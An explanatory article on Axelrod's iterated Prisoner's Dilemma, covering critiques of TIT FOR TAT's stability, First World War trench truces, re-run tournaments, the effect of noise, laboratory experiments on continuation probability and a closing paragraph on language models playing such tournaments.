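Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without random choices is evolutionarily stable, including TIT FOR TAT, and that this casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. When a strategy plays against itself, many situations never come up. A second strategy that would act differently only in those situations earns the same score, and can then outscore the first if a third strategy arrives.

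TIT FOR TWO TATS can overtake TIT FOR TAT if a few players defect on the first move and play TIT FOR TAT after that. A normal TIT FOR TAT player and one of these players take turns defecting for the rest of the game, which gives the normal player 23.7 points when w = 0.9. TIT FOR TWO TATS ignores the first defection and both players cooperate from then on, so it gets 27. Since the two strategies do equally well against everyone else, TIT FOR TWO TATS grows relative to TIT FOR TAT.

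García and van Veelen describe a path of this kind out of every equilibrium of the repeated game. They expect populations to move back and forth between cooperation and defection, however sophisticated the strategies are. They also cite a more favourable result from 1995, by Bendor and Swistak, that infinitely many strategies are "neutrally stable", meaning a rare newcomer may do as well as the natives but not better.

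Strict stability becomes possible if players sometimes make mistakes, as Boyd showed in a follow-up, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. Mistakes create situations that would otherwise never arise, so strategies that differ only in how they respond to those situations no longer tie. To be stable, a strategy must then be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, and TIT FOR TAT is not. If one of two TIT FOR TAT players defects by accident at w = 0.9, the other gets 26.3 points by retaliating, as the rule requires, and 30 by continuing to cooperate.

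None of these objections affects the lower limit on w. When w is below 2/3, alternating defection and cooperation earns more against TIT FOR TAT than TIT FOR TAT earns against itself, so TIT FOR TAT is unstable under a stricter definition of stability too. When w is above 2/3, no single player gains by abandoning TIT FOR TAT if everyone else uses it. The objections do refute the ratchet claim, because a cooperating population can drift into a state that defectors can exploit.

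### Where the phrase comes from

In Axelrod's work with Hamilton, w is the probability that two individuals will meet again. The abstract of his other 1981 paper, for political scientists, uses the word "conditions" and does not mention a shadow. The first chapter of the 1984 book introduces the image of a shadow cast back on the present, and the third restates the theorem as a requirement that this shadow be large enough. The full phrase, "the shadow of the future", appears in chapter 7, where the first piece of advice is to enlarge it. The book was later published in eight languages, which must have helped the phrase spread, but this does not establish that Axelrod used it first.

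### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's longest historical example is the Western Front in the First World War. It relies on a 1980 book by the British sociologist Tony Ashworth, who read diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all 57 British divisions. Between large battles, soldiers often held their fire or aimed to miss as long as the other side did the same. Ashworth estimated that this happened in about a third of the British units' tours in the trenches.

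In Axelrod's reading, the players are the battalions facing each other. Killing enemy soldiers weakened a unit that might soon attack, so each side had a reason to shoot regardless of what the other did. Yet both preferred quiet to constant mutual fire. Because the front hardly moved, the same units faced each other long enough to reciprocate.

Much evidence shows that soldiers understood reciprocity. One British soldier wrote that it would be very easy to shell the ration wagons crowding the road behind the German trenches, but that the Germans would then stop the British rations too. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole, to show what they could do if provoked. Soldiers often retaliated with two or three shots for every one they received, which is harsher than TIT FOR TAT. Battalions changed places about every eight days, and the departing soldiers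 explained the local arrangement to their replacements.

The generals wanted constant aggression but could not tell from headquarters who was aiming to miss. They could verify raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked the enemy's trenches and came back with prisoners or casualties. Hundreds of these raids destroyed the truces.

The trench truces are better evidence for reciprocity than for the threshold on w. Raids ended the truces by taking away the soldiers' freedom to cooperate, but the two sides still faced each other across the same ground, so this doesn't show what happens when w falls. Comparing the trenches with the mobile and very bloody fighting of August 1914 comes closer to a test of w, but digging in changed much else, including how exposed the men were. Axelrod also infers the payoffs from military logic, and a soldier who fires may give away his position and draw fire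 in return. If holding fire was safer whatever the enemy did, the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, and the shadow of the future isn't needed to explain the truces.

The model leaves out some of what happened. Soldiers sometimes arranged early truces by shouting across the lines, and they came to care about one another. After a sudden salvo, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blamed the "damned Prussian artillery". Axelrod takes this as a sign that cooperation itself had changed the payoffs.

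### Enlarging the shadow

Chapter 7 is for people who can set the terms on which others deal with each other. Its first recommendation is to make relationships last longer and meetings more frequent. A wedding, for example, is a public act that helps make a relationship last.

Meeting more often raises w, because w discounts payoffs per meeting rather than per year. Suppose two people value a payoff two years away at half its value today. If they meet every two years, w is 0.5, and TIT FOR TAT is not stable with the standard payoffs. If they meet every year, w is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, which is just above the threshold for stability.

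Negotiators can also raise w by dividing a large exchange into stages. Henry Kissinger arranged Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war in steps, each coordinated with Egyptian moves towards normal relations. Businesses ask for payment on large orders as the deliveries arrive. Smaller stages shrink the gains from cheating and from cooperating in the same proportion, so the threshold does not change. But w rises because the next stage comes sooner. Each side must still be able to see whether the other has kept its part of the bargain.

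Changing the payoffs can also help, by lowering the threshold instead of raising w. A penalty that cut the temptation from 5 points to 4 and left the other payoffs alone would lower the required w from 2/3 to 1/3, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

People also meet more often if they deal with fewer others. Birds with territories keep meeting the same neighbours, and staff keep meeting the same colleagues when an organisation groups related jobs together. Firms that want to keep their prices high have a similar reason to shut out new competitors, and in that case a regulator would want to shorten the shadow of the future.

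## Later tests: re-run tournaments and experiments with people

The code of Axelrod's first tournament has disappeared, but his report gives every program's score against every other. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used those scores to work out which program would have won under different rules. This is Amnon Rapoport, whose program with Stein came sixth in the first tournament, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TIT FOR TAT.

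### The first tournament under other rules

Rapoport and colleagues first changed the format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, ran a tournament within each group, and sent the three winners to a final. They repeated this for all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups. TIT FOR TAT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 percent of cases, but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 percent and Stein and Rapoport's 25 percent.

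The margins in these finals were often tiny. About 85 percent of the finalists were nice programs, which cooperate with one another until the last moves or to the very end. The scores show that Stein and Rapoport's program, like Tideman and Chieruzzi's, defected on the last two moves. In a final with TIT FOR TAT and Nydegger's program, Stein and Rapoport's program scores 600 points against each of them and 596 against its own copy, for a total of 1,796. The other two total 1,795 each. The new format therefore favours programs that exploit a known last move, an advantage they would not have had in the second tournament. Nice programs still won 99.7 percent of the time.

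Ranking the programs by wins instead of points changes the order far more. TIT FOR TAT comes last because it can never outscore an opponent. JOSS comes first, with 12 wins and 2 draws against the other fourteen programs. Rapoport and colleagues credit the 12 wins to a program by Feld, but in the scores they print, JOSS has those wins. They also point out that most sports rank competitors by wins. But a country in a trade dispute wants a good result for itself, and JOSS averaged only 304 points a game.

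They also object that a program's rank depends on games it does not play. TIT FOR TAT finished first partly because other nice programs did badly against DOWNING, and a player can learn little from their failures about how to treat one particular partner. This is a fair criticism of using the ranking as advice, although TIT FOR TAT's 597 points against DOWNING were a good result in themselves.

Rapoport and colleagues suspect that different payoffs would have produced a different winner. They did not run a tournament to check, but they cite simulations by Kretz in which the winner changed with the payoffs. They also cite experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, in which people's cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 percent across seven sets of payoffs. Cooperation was lowest with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. With those payoffs, TIT FOR TAT needs a w of about 0.96 to resist invasion,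 compared with 2/3 for Axelrod's.

### The second tournament, 25,000 times over

The Fortran code for the second tournament's programs survives, but the final code that ran the tournament does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the programs working on modern computers with as few changes as possible. Because some programs make random choices and Axelrod had played only five games for each pair, they ran the whole tournament 25,000 times, with the same five game lengths.

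TIT FOR TAT won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31 percent, and seven others won the rest. TIT FOR TAT was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's tournament, but with different random numbers another program would have won more than a third of the time.

Borufsen's program usually plays much like TIT FOR TAT, but it has rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 moves it checks how often the other player has cooperated, and it switches to defection if that player seems random or very uncooperative.

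Most programs finished within three places of their original rank. The biggest exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to 12th. Its code had a bug that could carry the count of an opponent's cooperative moves over into the next game, and Knight and colleagues corrected it. Axelrod may have run each game separately, in which case the bug never affected his results and the correction does not explain the fall. Champion's original score works out at 2.87 points a move, compared with 2.79 in the new runs, while TIT FOR TAT's is 2.88 in both. Axelrod may have used a version of Champion's program that no longer exists.

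### How much TIT FOR TAT owed to its opponents

The programs cooperated on 75 percent of all moves. Many entrants had read about TIT FOR TAT's first victory and had written programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. These conditions favored a program that answers cooperation with cooperation.

Knight and colleagues tested how easily newcomers could change the result. They took 209 other strategies from a modern software library and made small additions to the original field of 63 programs, trying every possible set of one, two, three or four newcomers. TIT FOR TAT still won between 61 and 85 percent of these tournaments, depending on the number of newcomers.

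When all 209 additional strategies joined at once, making a field of 272, Borufsen's program did best among the original entries and came 16th, ahead of TIT FOR TAT. Automated search methods had found the rules for eleven of the fifteen strategies that beat it. The best strategy developed without such methods, a variant of TIT FOR TAT called Omega TFT, came third.

The leading strategies cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. Their success fits a newer set of recommendations, which Knight and colleagues contrast with Axelrod's. Under these, players should still reciprocate, and should still be nice when games are long or free of mistakes, but they should also be a little envious, may be clever, and should adjust to how cooperative the others are. This advice suits a player who faces many opponents of very different quality. It would have been less useful in 1980,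 when most opponents retaliated.

### What one mistake does

None of Axelrod's games allowed for accidents. Suppose Ann and Bob both play TIT FOR TAT, and Ann defects by mistake on move 10. This starts the same echo as in the game with JOSS. Bob alone defects on move 11, Ann alone on move 12, and they keep alternating until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting.

Every move in such a game copies the other player's previous move, so an error passes along until another error reverses it. If each move has a chance e of going wrong, the chance that a player cooperates on move t is

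½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t

If two TIT FOR TAT players make errors on 1 percent of moves, each player's chance of cooperating is 68 percent on move 50 and 51 percent on move 200. However rare the errors are, in a long enough game the players average 2.25 points a move instead of 3, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins.

In his 2012 recollection, Axelrod accepted that simple reciprocity is vulnerable to misunderstandings and badly executed moves, and he recommended adding some generosity or contrition. Wu and Axelrod had compared these remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995).

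A generous version of TIT FOR TAT sometimes ignores a defection. If both players forgive one defection in three, an exchange of retaliation ends after an average of three chances to forgive. But a player who always defects also gains from this leniency.

A contrite version accepts retaliation for its own mistakes. In the example above, Ann would cooperate on move 12 instead of retaliating for Bob's defection. Bob would also cooperate, because Ann had cooperated on move 11, and the retaliation would end. Contrition doesn't make the strategy easier for a steady defector to exploit, but it only works if the player who made the mistake is contrite.

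Wu and Axelrod also considered Pavlov, a strategy that changes its choice after a low payoff. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, the victim gets 0 points and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. But against ALL D, Pavlov cooperates on every second move and gets 0 points each time.

Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, but that contrition restores cooperation more effectively against those who have.

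Knight and colleagues re-ran the second tournament with errors on 1 percent of moves. Cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and several programs from the middle of the ranking rose to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TIT FOR TAT. Knight and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because many entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if Axelrod had announced the errors.

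Some of the original entries did surprisingly well in the larger field when the games included errors. The best of them came fifth out of 272 with a 1 percent error rate and third with a 5 percent rate. These entries' extra rules may have been of little use in Axelrod's error-free games but valuable when errors occurred.

### Testing w on people

These tournaments did not vary w, the probability that the game continues after each move, so they could not test Axelrod's claim that cooperation depends on it. Researchers can test this claim in the laboratory by varying w and telling players its value.

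The first results were unclear. In a 1978 experiment, Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found that 19 percent of people cooperated on the first move when the chance of another move was about 0.1, and 36 percent when it was about 0.9. In their next experiment, in 1983, the rates were 18 percent at about 0.1, 37 percent at 0.5, and 29 percent at about 0.9. The participants played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

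In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students in Los Angeles play one another for money. The students were anonymous, and no two met in more than one game. In half the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die determined after each move whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives games of one, two or four moves on average. In the other sessions, the students knew their games would last exactly one, two or four moves.

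This comparison matters because a higher chance of continuing also makes games longer. People might cooperate more simply because they expect more moves, even if they know which move will be last. The table shows the percentage of students who cooperated, leaving out the first three games under each rule, when they were still learning.

| Rule | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one move | 10 | | |
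| Chance of 1/2 | 31 | 26 | |
| Exactly two moves | 13 | 7 | |
| Chance of 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 35 |
| Exactly four moves | 35 | 22 | 11 |

Over all moves, the students cooperated 9 percent of the time when the chance of continuing was 0, 27 percent when it was 1/2, and 38 percent when it was 3/4. They also cooperated more when the length was uncertain than in games of known length with the same average number of moves. When they knew they had reached the fourth and last move, they cooperated about as rarely as in a game of one move. This is good evidence that the possibility of another meeting in itself increases cooperation. But in the games of exactly four moves, a third of the students cooperated at the start, contrary to the backward argument from a known last move.

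Dal Bó also tested the theoretical threshold. Steady mutual cooperation requires a w of at least 0.54 with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, but only 0.45 with payoffs of 100, 75, 45 and 10. When w was 1/2, which is between these thresholds, both players cooperated on 3 percent of moves with the first set of payoffs and on 19 percent with the second. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but most students did not cooperate steadily even when the theory allowed it.

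### Passing the threshold is not enough

Perhaps people needed more practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 students in New York each play between 23 and 77 repeated games with changing partners. They used payoffs of T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and two probabilities that the game would continue after each round.

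Two thresholds could matter here. One is the lowest w at which mutual cooperation can last if players answer any defection by defecting forever. The other is how likely a partner must be to cooperate before cooperating is worth the risk. The second uses the same calculation that gave one-seventeenth as the minimum share of TIT FOR TAT players, meeting at random in a population of defectors at w = 0.9, but applies it to a player's belief about a stranger instead of the make-up of a population.

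| R | Chance of continuing | Lowest w for lasting cooperation | Belief needed to cooperate | Cooperation on first moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 0.72 | Never worthwhile | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Only the first row falls below the threshold. In that row, cooperation on the first move of a game dropped from 29 percent early in the sessions to under 6 percent after more than a hundred moves. The other five rows all meet the threshold, but their cooperation rates range from 19 to 85 percent. Cooperation was common only where it was worthwhile even for a player who had considerable doubts about the partner.

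In the second row, where R = 32, TIT FOR TAT needs a w of 0.9, because a player who alternates between defection and cooperation can exploit it at lower values. The harsher rule of defecting forever after the other player's first defection needs only 0.72. A 3/4 chance of another round is therefore enough for the harsher rule but not for TIT FOR TAT.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, later combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation chances. The pooled data suggest that the early experiments found little effect from the chance of continuing because participants had played few games. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in the first game, and from 20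 to 81 percent by the fifteenth.

The pooled data also showed a clear difference at the threshold. By the seventh game, first-move cooperation averaged 14 percent where the theory ruled out lasting cooperation and 49 percent where it allowed it. But rates above the threshold varied widely. One reason is the sucker's payoff, which affects how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects, though it doesn't affect the basic threshold.

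People also learned from chance events in earlier games. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely after a game of 15 moves than after one of 5. Two groups playing under identical rules can therefore develop different habits.

Participants often behaved as if they were using the strategies in Axelrod's theory. Researchers estimated how common each strategy was by finding the mix that best fitted people's moves. ALL D, TIT FOR TAT and the rule of defecting forever after one defection accounted for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 cases the survey compares. When R was 48 and the chance of continuing was 3/4, TIT FOR TAT had an estimated share of 55 percent and ALL D had zero. When R was 32 and the chance was 1/2, TIT FOR TAT had 7 percent and ALL D had 91 percent.

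In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in similar tournaments and told them the chance that the game would end after each move. As that chance rose from 10 to 25 to 75 percent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 85, 77 and 2 percent of moves, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88, 87 and 96 percent. Both were small models that newer ones have overtaken, and each tournament ran only once, so the contrast may not hold for language models in general.
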